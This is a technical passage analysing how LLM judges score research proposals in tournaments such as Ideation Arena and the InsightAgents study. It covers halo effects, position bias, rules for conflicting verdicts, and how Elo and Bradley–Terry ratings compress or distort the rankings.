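Halo also affects LLM judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 2,377 student essays and measured how much the scores for different aspects of an essay moved together beyond what the quality of the writing would explain. Scoring each aspect in a separate call halved this effect. The study found no credible evidence that the models were worse than trained human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion in its main experiments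 for the same reason. Both tournaments of proposals collect all five verdicts in one answer, so those verdicts probably contain some halo.

The correlation also depends on which systems are compared. The *Ideation Arena* leaderboard runs from GPT-4o in an old agent framework, with an overall rating of 675, to GPT-5.1, with 1,294. Over this range, the correlation mostly reflects the gap between weak and strong systems. Among the eight systems ranked 5th to 12th, the correlation between novelty and feasibility ratings is only 0.36. Some of the drop is due to random error, which matters more when ratings are close together. In reviews of individual ideas, Si and colleagues found almost no correlation between novelty and feasibility (−0.07).

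It depends on the judge as well. Li and colleagues published ratings of the same six methods by human researchers and three LLM judges. From these, one can calculate how closely novelty and feasibility go together for each judge:

| Judge | Correlation between novelty and feasibility |
|---|---|
| Human researchers | 0.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 |

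Six methods are too few for precise figures, but the differences are large. The methods' overall quality cannot explain them, because both judges rated the same methods. It is unclear from the figures which judge was right. Claude may have separated the criteria better than the researchers did, or it may have assumed that original ideas are hard to carry out.

### Where novelty and feasibility separate

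In the 2026 tournament, novelty and feasibility gave opposite results for the same pair of systems, which would not happen if the judge scored both from a single general impression. In the online setting, InsightAgents scored 89.0% against AI Scientist-v2 on novelty under GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.0% under Claude Opus 4.8, but only 26.0% and 16.0% on feasibility. Offline, its feasibility scores were higher, at 36.5% and 23.0%, but it still lost on that criterion.

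The two criteria diverged only among the strongest systems, though. InsightAgents also beat the two weaker systems on feasibility, with 80.0% and 68.5% against Chain of Ideas and 90.0% and 73.2% against ResearchAgent. This matches the pattern in *Ideation Arena*, where the criteria agree when systems vary widely in quality and diverge when systems are closer in quality.

An experiment by Ma and colleagues also suggests that the criteria are partly separate. They replaced the debate in InsightAgents with a single agent that wrote and revised the proposal, and had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two versions on 30 topics. The version without debate scored 19.2% on novelty and 11.7% on expected effectiveness, but 51.7% on feasibility. If judging a proposal less novel had lowered the judge's opinion of it on every other criterion, the feasibility score should have been low too.

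The judges' explanations suggest a more specific reason than original research being harder to carry out. Ma and colleagues analysed 6,000 explanations, covering every online comparison between InsightAgents and another system. The labels show which proposal each explanation favoured on seven properties, such as originality, precision and ease of execution. Explanations that discussed originality or the quality of the planned evidence favoured InsightAgents in 82% to 99% of cases, depending on the opponent. In comparisons with AI Scientist-v2, explanations that discussed ease of execution favoured AI Scientist-v2 in 80.1% of cases.

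InsightAgents lost 309 feasibility verdicts to AI Scientist-v2 under the two judges together. The explanations mentioned these barriers, often more than one at a time:

| Barrier in the InsightAgents proposal | Share of the 309 explanations |
|---|---|
| Scale, access to data or the number of parts to integrate | 76.1% |
| Human annotation | 52.8% |
| Custom apparatus | 39.8% |
| A problem that someone would have to solve first | 34.6% |

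The judges objected to plans like the memory proposal's, in which three people would label every test case and three raters would then assess the outputs on the cases held back for the final test. InsightAgents' instructions discourage human annotation unless the claim cannot be tested without it, but its debates evidently produced such plans anyway. A keyword search of 270 of the explanations found concerns about computing in fewer than 10%.

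Only one of those 270 explanations described an InsightAgents proposal as infeasible, impossible or impractical. The rest described the proposal as harder to carry out than its rival. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, under which lower cost or a shorter schedule alone should not decide between two credible plans. An unsolved problem is a good reason to vote against a proposal on feasibility, but the need to pay annotators is a weaker one. A low feasibility rating in this tournament mostly means that the study is more work, so a laboratory with money and staff could reasonably ignore the rating.

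### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

The coding seems reliable. Two LLM coders working independently agreed closely on each property, and when Ma and colleagues repeated the labelling with the InsightAgents proposal identified, 97.7% of the labels stayed the same. This supports using the figures to describe what the judges wrote, but Ma and colleagues warn that the factors in an explanation may not be the ones that determined the preference.

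That warning is reasonable. Each explanation has to cite specific content, so a judge that preferred a proposal for its confident tone would have to cite something else, and almost every plan has an annotation step or a missing control it could mention. The judge writes the reason before the digit, so the reason may influence the verdict, but the judge may also have preferred one proposal beforehand. A verdict can also fail to follow from the stated reasons, as in many of the wrong verdicts on chatbot answers that Jeong and colleagues examined.

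A direct test would remove the human annotation from an InsightAgents proposal, leave everything else unchanged, and have the judge compare it with the same rival again. If annotation caused the original feasibility verdict, the verdict should change more often than it does after an irrelevant edit of similar size. The closest published evidence comes from two reduced versions of InsightAgents, which Ma and colleagues describe as proposing simpler ideas. The full system's proposals averaged 9.1 experimental components (datasets, baselines, experimental designs and human annotations). The version averaging 8.6 components scored 55.0% on feasibility against the full system, and the version averaging 7.5 scored 51.7%. With 30 topics, both results could be due to chance, and they give little support to the idea that fewer components make the judge more favourable.

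### What an equal-weight average assumes

The overall rating is an unweighted average, so a high rating on one criterion can make up for a low one on another. The invented proposal could therefore come out ahead even though nobody could carry it out. A minimum standard for feasibility would prevent this, but pairwise verdicts cannot provide one because they show only which of two plans is more feasible.

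Conference reviewers can judge a paper as a whole instead of averaging scores on separate criteria. The ICML review form has one overall evaluation with six options, ranging from papers the reviewer would fight to accept to papers they would fight to reject, and the reviewer justifies the choice in writing. Reviewers can also tick a box for papers creative enough to accept despite weaknesses in execution, which lets one quality outweigh the others.

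Experts may not weight the criteria equally either. In the reviews that Si and colleagues collected, the overall score correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. That study covered only ideas for prompting language models, which are fairly cheap to test, so feasibility may have mattered less than it would for a proposal that needs a laboratory or a clinical trial.

InsightAgents would stay in first place even if feasibility had considerably more weight. In the online setting, with the other four criteria sharing the rest equally, AI Scientist-v2 would tie with it only if feasibility had about 68% of the weight under GPT-5.6 Sol, or 48% under Claude Opus 4.8.

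The result is less secure if some of the criteria measure nearly the same thing. Novelty, significance and expected effectiveness, the three criteria on which InsightAgents leads under both judges, make up 60% of the average. Suppose all three partly reflect one quality, such as intellectual ambition, and are combined into one criterion with the same weight as feasibility and clarity. InsightAgents would still lead under GPT-5.6 Sol, by 138 points, but under Claude Opus 4.8 it would lose first place, going from 140 points ahead to 9 behind. There is no proof that the three belong together, and one sign that they may not is that the version without debate lost far less on significance (40.0%) than on the other two.

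## Presentation order and what judging both orders corrects

An LLM judge may prefer a proposal because it comes first or second in the prompt, a tendency called *position bias*. If a tournament showed each pair in only one order, this bias could raise or lower a method's rating, so the 2024 and 2026 tournaments used both orders. *Order-swap consistency* is the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same winner, or declares a tie, in both orders.

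### Early measurements

Two papers documented in 2023 that presentation order affects an LLM judge's verdicts. One of them, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-4 compare answers by two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions. Vicuna won on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. With ChatGPT as the judge, the bias was stronger and favoured the second answer. Vicuna then won on 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second. The prompt had told both judges not to let the order affect their judgment.

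The bias mattered much less when one answer was clearly better. Against a weaker chatbot, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna won 92.5% of GPT-4's verdicts in either position. Swapping the order changed only 4 of the 80 verdicts, compared with 37 when the opponent was ChatGPT.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) made the test deliberately hard by asking judges to compare two answers that GPT-3.5 had given to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. GPT-3.5 favoured the first answer in 50.0% of cases and the second in 1.2%. ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, had favoured the second in the other study, so the direction of the bias is not fixed for a given model.

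Part of what looks like position bias can be a preference for a label. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases when it was labelled "Assistant A", but in only 11.2% when the researchers exchanged the labels. A judge of proposals could likewise prefer the label "idea0" to "idea1". Swapping the proposals balances both preferences, but it cannot show which one the judge has.

### The bias in current judges

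Newer models still have position bias. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six models on 200 school reading texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays with human grades. The table gives each judge's consistency and, among the pairs where its verdict changed, the percentage in which it favoured the first text.

| Judge | Reading texts: consistency | Reading texts: changes favouring first | Essays: consistency | Essays: changes favouring first |
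|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78 | 61 | 79 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80 | 97 | 73 | 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79 | 89 | 78 | 2 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84 | 89 | 83 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 100 | 34 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 99 | 84 | 86 |

When swapping the order of two texts changed the verdict, GPT-5.4 mini and both Ministral models almost always favoured the first for reading texts and the second for essays. Because the bias varies with the type of text, a researcher cannot measure it on chatbot answers and subtract it from verdicts on research proposals.

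As in 2023, most of the changes occurred on close pairs. When judging reading texts, GPT-5.4 mini was consistent on 66% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest differences in human ratings, and on 96% in the quarter with the largest.

The strength of the bias also varies between judges on the same material. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three judges on a collection of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first on one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38, which is close to no bias by comparison. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on chatbot answers that contain advertising, swapping the order changed the verdicts of eight judges in 31.4% of cases on average, and those of the best judge in 24.4%. Rates can be much higher for small models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured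 76.2% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, against 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### Swap tests on research proposals

*Ideation Arena* reports the largest swap test on research proposals, in which eleven LLM judges compared the same 500 pairs in both orders. The table shows their consistency on overall quality and their accuracy in each order. Accuracy is agreement with the experts' votes, with half credit where the experts called a tie.

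| Judge | Consistency (%) | Accuracy, original order (%) | Accuracy, swapped order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.5 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 88.1 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.6 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| Kimi K2 (Thinking) | 83.8 | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 79.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.2 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 77.8 | 63.5 | 63.4 |
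| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 67.2 |
| Mistral Large | 70.6 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 |

When the order of the proposals was swapped, GPT-4o changed its answer on more than half of the pairs, yet its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. The platform had assigned the original positions at random, so the experts' preferred proposal came first about as often as second. A judge that favours the first position gains accuracy on pairs where the preferred proposal is first and loses it on the others. Swapping the order reverses these gains and losses, so overall accuracy stays about the same. Stable accuracy is therefore not evidence that a judge is free of position bias.

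GPT-4o was also the judge in the original Idea Arena, so its low consistency raises doubts about the 2024 ratings. But OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o, and the two studies may have used different ones. *Chain of Ideas* and *Ideation Arena* both identify the judge only as "GPT-4o", although *Chain of Ideas* specifies the May 2024 version for generating ideas. Their judging prompts also contain different questions. The 45.0% figure is therefore a reason to suspect strong position bias in the 2024 tournament, but it does not measure that bias.

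Ma and colleagues measured consistency in the 2026 tournament itself, on all 600 pairs of proposals in each setting.

| Criterion | GPT-5.6 Sol, online | Claude Opus 4.8, online | GPT-5.6 Sol, offline | Claude Opus 4.8, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 89.5 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 87.2 |
| Significance | 83.2 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 72.3 |
| Feasibility | 92.2 | 82.3 | 91.7 | 80.3 |
| Clarity | 91.2 | 74.2 | 92.0 | 76.0 |
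| Expected effectiveness | 90.5 | 86.0 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent than Claude Opus 4.8 on every criterion. Claude Opus 4.8 changed more than a quarter of its online verdicts on significance and clarity when the order was reversed. These averages include many one-sided pairs, such as InsightAgents against Chain of Ideas, so the judges were probably less consistent when comparing the methods closest in quality.

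However, closeness does not explain all the differences between criteria. Online, Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of the four methods spanned 517 points for clarity and 423 for feasibility. Closeness alone would have made its clarity verdicts more consistent, but they changed more often than its feasibility verdicts.

### A model of position bias

A simple model shows what comparing both orders corrects. Let *d* be the true difference in quality between proposal *i* and its opponent, as this judge would see it without position bias. Let *b* be the bonus for coming first, which is negative if the judge favours the second position. Then

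P(*i* wins when it comes first) = σ(*d* + *b*)

P(*i* wins when it comes second) = σ(*d* − *b*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. One unit of *d* equals about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

Suppose *d* = 1 and *b* = 2. Without the bonus, *i* would win σ(1) = 73.1% of the time. With it, *i* wins σ(3) = 95.3% when it comes first and σ(−1) = 26.9% when it comes second. The average is 61.1%, which corresponds to a gap of 78 Elo points instead of 174.

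Averaging the two orders keeps the bias from favoring either proposal, because each gets the bonus once. If the proposals are equally good, each wins exactly half of the verdicts. But averaging does not recover the true difference in quality, because the bonus determines many verdicts that quality would otherwise have influenced. The next table shows how this depends on the size of the bonus, again with *d* = 1.

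| Bonus *b* | First wins if both are equal | *i* wins when first | *i* wins when second | Average | Apparent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 174 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 164 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 139 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 78 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 35 |

A small bonus for the proposal shown first does little harm. A judge that picks the first of two equal proposals 62% of the time loses only 10 of the 174 points.

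*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) derives a formula for the loss. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equal proposals, and let *D* = 2*p* − 1, the probability of picking the first minus that of picking the second. When proposals are nearly equal, a small gain in quality raises the chance of winning in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1/4 for an unbiased judge. A biased judge therefore responds 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − *D*² times as strongly as an unbiased one. With *b* = 2, *D* is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42. The example keeps slightly more of the gap, about 45%, because the compression weakens as the true difference grows.

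The formula also fits real verdicts. Liu and colleagues estimated the position bias of 18 judges on one set of questions and used it to predict how much weaker each judge's response to quality would appear on another set. For the 15 judges that allowed a comparison, the predicted and observed losses correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. After averaging over both orders, the typical judge kept 93% of its response to quality, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%. One model picked the first answer more than 99% of the time, so its averaged verdicts contain almost no information about quality.

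### What the compression does to a ranking

If the bonus is the same for every pair, compression cannot put a worse method above a better one in the long run, because the average still rises with *d*, but it does make the order harder to establish. If the two verdicts on each topic are independent, the tournament in the example would need about 2.7 times as many topics as one with an unbiased judge to establish the lead with the same confidence.

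Compression also affects the overall rating, which is the average of five criteria. A strong position bias on one criterion shrinks the gaps on it, so that criterion counts for less than a fifth of the overall rating. For example, AI Scientist-v2 led InsightAgents by 130 points on clarity in the online setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 may have understated that lead. Correcting this would hardly change the result, because InsightAgents led by 140 points overall and the clarity gap would have to be more than six times as large to produce a draw.

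The size of a lead is also hard to compare between judges. GPT-4o's ratings put Chain of Ideas 108 points ahead of the next automated system. If GPT-4o was as sensitive to order in Idea Arena as in the later test, that sensitivity narrowed the lead, and the true gap was larger. The human evaluators' ratings gave a smaller lead of 56 points, so the comparison shows no sign that GPT-4o's lead was narrowed, but disagreement among the evaluators would have narrowed theirs too.

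A better correction is to estimate the position bonus along with the ratings. The Bradley–Terry model, which fits one strength per method to all the verdicts, can include a term for position. *DIAL* (2026) notes that statisticians had such extensions in the 1970s. Liu and colleagues' model gives each judge its own position term, along with terms for length and model family. Adding only the position term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23% on four datasets. On one of them, the model ranked Claude-v1 above GPT-4 without the term but put GPT-4 first with it, as human votes did.

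Estimating the bonus from presentation order requires a record of which proposal came first in each comparison. The total wins, losses and ties for each pair of methods are not enough.

### Rules for conflicting verdicts

When the two orders produce different winners, the organisers must decide how to count the result. In the example with *d* = 1 and *b* = 2, suppose that the two verdicts are independent. The better proposal then wins both in 0.953 × 0.269 = 26% of cases and loses both in 0.047 × 0.731 = 3%. In the remaining 71%, the verdicts conflict. Different rules turn these same outcomes into very different results:

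| Rule | Result for the better proposal | Apparent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge, for comparison | 73.1% | 174 |
| Conflict counts as half a win for each | 61.1% | 78 |
| Drop conflicts | 88.1% | 347 |
| Credit only double wins | 25.6% | not applicable |

Counting a conflict as half a win for each proposal is the same calculation as averaging the two orders, so it also gives 61.1%. Ma and colleagues effectively use this rule for their direct comparison scores.

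Dropping conflicts instead exaggerates the difference. The odds of a double win against a double loss are e^(*d* + *b*) × e^(*d* − *b*) = e^(2*d*), so the bonus cancels out but the true difference counts twice. Halving the resulting gap of 347 points recovers the correct 174 only if the verdicts are independent. If the judge always repeats its verdicts and the variation comes from the topics, the same average difference can give a win rate of 85.0% after dropping conflicts, and half of the corresponding gap is only 151 points. The half-win rule gives 61.1% under both assumptions, so its error is easier to predict.

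Researchers often credit only double wins when they test a judge against known answers. *Amulet* (2025), for example, counts GPT-4o as correct only if it picks the better chatbot response in both orders. This is a reasonable test of reliability, but it would be misleading as a score for a proposal, since the better proposal in the example would get 25.6%.

The rule for handling conflicts also affects reported agreement rates. Zheng and colleagues counted conflicts as ties and found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 66% of 1,343 comparisons on the first question of each conversation. When they left out all ties, including those from conflicts, agreement rose to 85% of the remaining 859. The two figures are not directly comparable, because random answers would have reached 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. The second figure also excludes 36% of the comparisons.

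Rules can also differ when the judge picks a winner in one order and calls a tie in the other. Counting the verdicts separately gives the winner 0.75. Zheng and colleagues require a win in both orders, so they score this as a tie, worth 0.5. In their comparison with human annotators, Ma and colleagues combined the two orders and called a tie only when both proposals had the same number of wins, so the winner gets the full point.

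Conflicting verdicts can also help identify which comparisons a human should check. Wang and colleagues collected six GPT-4 verdicts per question, three in each order, and referred the 20% of questions with the most mixed verdicts to people. Agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%. The answers to the referred questions came from that same majority, so they were correct by definition. The gain still implies that GPT-4 was wrong on about 9 of the 16 referred questions, or 56%, compared with 38% of all 80.

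### Order effects and random variation

A verdict can change without position bias, because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, as Yagubyan's repeated comparisons showed. In the model, an unbiased judge with *d* = 1 would still give inconsistent verdicts on 39% of pairs if each verdict were an independent draw.

The direction of the changes helps to distinguish position bias from random variation. Without position bias, the judge should pick the proposal shown first in both orders about as often as it picks the one shown second in both. With a bonus of 2 for the first position, it would pick the one shown first both times in 69.6% of pairs and the one shown second both times in 1.3%. Random variation alone cannot explain the 794-to-1 split for Claude Haiku 4.5 in *BayesJudge*.

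The consistency figures for research proposals do not separate these causes. GPT-4o's 45.0% is below the 50% that a coin flip between the two proposals would give. This suggests position bias, although frequent switches to or from a tie could also lower the figure. For a judge that is 80% or 90% consistent, random variation alone could explain the changes. A direct test would repeat each comparison in the same order and in the opposite order. If verdicts changed equally often in both cases, the test would show no sign of an order effect.

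In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues had the judge score both answers and averaged the scores over six calls. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 60.9% of questions when all six calls used one randomly chosen order, and on 62.5% when three calls used each order. For ChatGPT, the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%. Both judges did better with balanced orders, but on 80 questions the gains were only one or two questions each.

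A tournament could instead make one call per pair in a random order and spend the savings on more topics. Zheng and colleagues suggest random positions for large evaluations, since the bias averages out. Which design is better depends on the judge. In the example with *b* = 2, averaging two opposite-order calls on one topic gives about half the variance of averaging two random-order calls on different topics. If the judge is unbiased and always gives the same verdict on the same pair, a second call on the same topic adds nothing, so the money is better spent on a new topic.

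### What swapping cannot correct

Judging each pair in both orders balances only the biases that depend on a proposal's position. A preference for longer texts, a certain style or the judge's own model family favors the same proposal in both orders, so swapping does not correct it.

The calculation also assumes that every proposal gains the same bonus from coming first, which may be false. A detailed proposal might make the next one look thin, while a short proposal would not. Suppose two equally good proposals gain bonuses of 2 and 1 when they come first. The one with the larger bonus wins 88.1% of the time in first place and 26.9% in second, for an average of 57.5% instead of 50%. If one method consistently produces proposals with a larger first-place bonus, judging both orders does not remove its advantage.

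*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges are also sensitive to the order in which a prompt lists several criteria. Swapping the proposals does not correct this bias, because the criteria stay in the same order in both calls. Organisers could vary the order of the criteria between topics, or ask about each criterion separately.

A consistent judge is not necessarily accurate. In *Ideation Arena*, Qwen3-Max was the most consistent judge but agreed with the experts less often than Kimi K2 did. Among the ten judges other than GPT-4o, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is only about 0.14. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding three example judgments to the prompt, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

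Across Brocai and Becker's 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on pairs that people had rated far apart had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which was not statistically significant. An inconsistent verdict on two nearly equal texts may reflect how close they are, but on a clearly unequal pair it suggests that the judge missed the difference. Gemma 3 4B was consistent on only 22% of the reading-text pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, yet their rankings had similar correlations with the human one, at 0.68 and 0.69.

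## From verdicts to Elo ratings

Elo ratings condense a method's results against all its opponents into one number per criterion. Arpad Elo developed the system to rate chess players on a common scale even though they face different opponents.

### What a rating gap predicts

The expected score of method A against method B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

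A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two methods with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. Every 400 rating points of difference multiplies the odds by ten, so a gap of 400 gives odds of 10 to 1 (90.9%) and a gap of 800 gives 100 to 1 (99.0%). A score of *S* corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(*S*/(1 − *S*)).

| Gap | Expected score | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.2% | Real Paper over Chain of Ideas, judged by GPT-4o in 2024 |
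| 56 | 58.0% | Chain of Ideas over the next automated system, judged by people in 2024 |
| 108 | 65.1% | Chain of Ideas over the next automated system, judged by GPT-4o in 2024 |
| 216 | 77.6% | InsightAgents over AI Scientist-v2, judged by GPT-5.6 Sol online in 2026 |
| 535 | 95.6% | InsightAgents over Chain of Ideas, judged by GPT-5.6 Sol online in 2026 |

The 56-point lead comes from the 2024 preprint. The version of *Chain of Ideas* published in November 2025 reports a 65-point lead, which raises the expected score only from 58% to 59%.

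### Rating one game at a time

In Elo's procedure, all players start with the same rating, and each game changes a player's rating to

R_new = R + K(S − E)

where *S* is the actual score and *K* sets how far one game can move the rating. Beating a much weaker opponent earns almost nothing, while an upset earns nearly *K* points. The loser gives up what the winner gains, so the average rating stays the same.

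The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and *K* is 32. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points, and the ratings become 1,016 and 984. A now has an expected score of 54.6%, so if it loses the next game, it drops 17.5 points to 998.5. If A loses first and then wins, it ends at 1,001.5. Each has won once in both cases, but the winner of the last game finishes about three points ahead.

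Giving recent games more weight is reasonable in chess, where players improve or decline. Proposals in a tournament never change, and the order in which a program reads the results is arbitrary.

With a long record, the effect of verdict order can be much larger than three points. When the same verdicts are shuffled and the ratings recalculated, the final gap between two methods varies with a standard deviation of roughly √(174*K*). For *K* = 32, that is about 75 points, more than Chain of Ideas' lead in the human evaluation.

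A smaller *K* reduces this variation, to about 26 points for *K* = 4, but the ratings then move more slowly from their starting values. If one of two methods wins 90.6% of 200 verdicts, the gap between their ratings should be 393 points, but a single pass with *K* = 4 brings it only to about 280. Organisers can avoid both problems by going through the record many times in random orders and averaging the results.

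### Fitting all the verdicts at once

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, avoids the question of order by using all the verdicts at once. *Ideation Arena* uses it for its leaderboard. Each method *i* has a strength *s*_i, and the probability that it beats method *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*s*_i − *s*_j)))

For each comparison, let *y* be 1 if *i* won, 0 if *j* won and 0.5 for a tie. The program looks for the strengths that maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how well they explain the verdicts:

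ln L = Σ [*y* ln P(*i* beats *j*) + (1 − *y*) ln P(*j* beats *i*)]

The method then converts the strengths to the Elo scale. If the strengths average zero, an idea with strength *s*_i has a rating of 1,000 + (400/ln 10) × *s*_i, or about 1,000 + 174 × *s*_i. A rating gap corresponds to the same expected score as in Elo's formula because both use the same curve.

If A and B each win one game, the likelihood is highest when they are equally strong, so both get a rating of 1,000 regardless of who won first. If A wins 60 of 100 games, the best fit puts A 70 points ahead.

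*LigBench* shows that an Elo update is one step of gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry model, with a single game as data. Gradient descent improves a fit by making small corrections. Elo makes one correction per game and stops after the last game, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit continues until no change in the strengths improves the likelihood.

At that point, each method's predicted total score equals its actual total. In a complete round-robin, the ratings on one criterion therefore rank the methods in the same order as their average scores. A higher-rated method has a higher predicted score against every shared opponent, and more than 50% against the lower-rated method itself, so its total must be higher too. Organisers who only want a ranking on one criterion could skip the rating model and report average scores.

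The model is more useful when the pairings are incomplete, because a system's average score then depends partly on which opponents it faced, and the model corrects for that. In *Ideation Arena*, for example, the 24 systems form 276 pairs, and the 6,000 votes average about 22 per pair.

However, assuming one strength per method rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The ratings also have no finite best fit when one method wins every comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred InsightAgents to Chain of Ideas on expected effectiveness in all 200 online verdicts, so the best-fitting gap from those verdicts alone would be infinite. The published gap is 818 points because the comparisons with the other two methods limit it.

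### What a half-win does

Counting a tie as half a win keeps the arithmetic simple, but it treats 200 ties the same as 100 wins and 100 losses. It also narrows the rating gaps between methods. For example, a method with 30 wins, 10 losses and 60 ties scores 60% when ties count as half-wins, which corresponds to an Elo gap of 70 points. If the ties are excluded, it scores 75%, which corresponds to 191 points.

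Ratings from judges who use ties differently are therefore hard to compare. In the human evaluation by Ma and colleagues, one annotator called a tie in 30% to 83% of the comparisons involving InsightAgents, depending on the criterion. The other annotator and both LLM judges did so in at most 17%. Ratings based on the first annotator's rankings would be closer together even if all the judges agreed on which proposals were better.

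In *Ideation Arena*, experts can also answer "Both Bad". The leaderboard counts this as a tie, which discards the judgment that neither proposal was acceptable. As a check, the researchers added an imaginary proposal of acceptable quality and counted each "Both Bad" as a win for it over both real proposals. The rankings hardly changed, correlating at 0.998 or higher with the originals. Experts rarely chose "Both Bad", using it in 0.4% of comparisons for the six highest-ranked systems and 4.5% for the six lowest.

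### Which procedure the two tournaments used

*Chain of Ideas* describes the calculation in one sentence, which cites two earlier papers on ranking chatbots. Neither the text nor the appendix gives the value of *K*, the starting rating or the order in which comparisons were processed. The published ratings average 1,000 for each judge, which would result from either sequential updates starting at 1,000 or a Bradley–Terry fit centred on 1,000.

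Ma and colleagues do not state their procedure either, but they publish enough results to narrow it down. In an exact Bradley–Terry fit, the ratings would reproduce InsightAgents' average score over its three opponents. For the significance criterion with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the published ratings predict 80.4%, but the actual average is 79.5%. Across the five criteria and two judges in the online setting, the gap ranges from almost nothing to 0.9 percentage points.

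That is more than rounding would explain, so the ratings are probably not an exact fit to the published scores. It is also much less than a single pass with *K* = 32 would typically produce. Sequential updates with a small *K*, or an average over many orders, would explain the pattern. Either way, the order of the games seems to have had little influence on the 2026 ratings. Nobody can run this check on the 2024 ratings, because *Chain of Ideas* does not give the score for each pair of methods.

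### How well the ratings reproduce the scores

The published results also show how well a single Elo rating per method describes the verdicts. The table compares InsightAgents' predicted and actual scores against AI Scientist-v2 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the online setting.

| Criterion | Rating gap | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 392.8 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| Significance | 211.9 | 77.2% | 74.0% |
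| Feasibility | −143.3 | 30.5% | 26.0% |
| Clarity | 224.5 | 78.5% | 77.0% |
| Expected effectiveness | 393.2 | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| Average | 215.9 | 77.6% | 70.8% |

On the individual criteria, the predictions are 1.5 to 4.5 points too high, mainly because a method's rating also has to fit its results against the other opponents. On feasibility, InsightAgents did better against ResearchAgent (90.0%) than its rating predicts (85.9%) and worse against AI Scientist-v2. No single rating could match both results, so the published one is a compromise. Errors of this size do not matter much for a ranking, but the direct score is a better measure of how one particular pair compares.

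The last row has a larger error of 6.8 percentage points. The average of the five predicted scores is 73.5%, so only 2.7 percentage points of the error come from the fit. The other 4.1 come from averaging the ratings before converting them into a score. Under Claude Opus 4.8, the average gap of 140 Elo points predicts a score of 69.2%, the five separate predictions average 62.9%, and the actual score is 61.5%.

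### Why one lopsided criterion can dominate

The same increase in win rate adds more rating points when a method already wins most of its comparisons. Ten more wins in 200 verdicts against an opponent widen the rating gap by 35 points if they raise the method's win rate from 50% to 55%, but by about 425 points if they raise it from 94.5% to 99.5%. Averaging ratings across criteria therefore gives a few extra wins on a one-sided criterion far more influence than the same number of wins on a close one.

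Averaging Elo gaps across criteria can even reverse a result. If method A wins 95% of its comparisons with method B on novelty but only 35% on each of the other four criteria, A leads by 511 points on novelty and trails by 108 on each of the others. A is then 16 points ahead on average, even though it lost on four of the five criteria and won only 47% of the verdicts.

The effect is visible in 2026, though less extreme. Novelty and expected effectiveness, two of the five criteria, account for 73% of the average lead of InsightAgents over AI Scientist-v2 under GPT-5.6 Sol. The ratings of the four methods span 818 points on expected effectiveness but only 338 on significance, so expected effectiveness has much more influence even though the two criteria have equal weights. Some of this difference in span may come from the judge rather than the proposals, because a stronger position bias on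 a criterion compresses the rating gaps on it.

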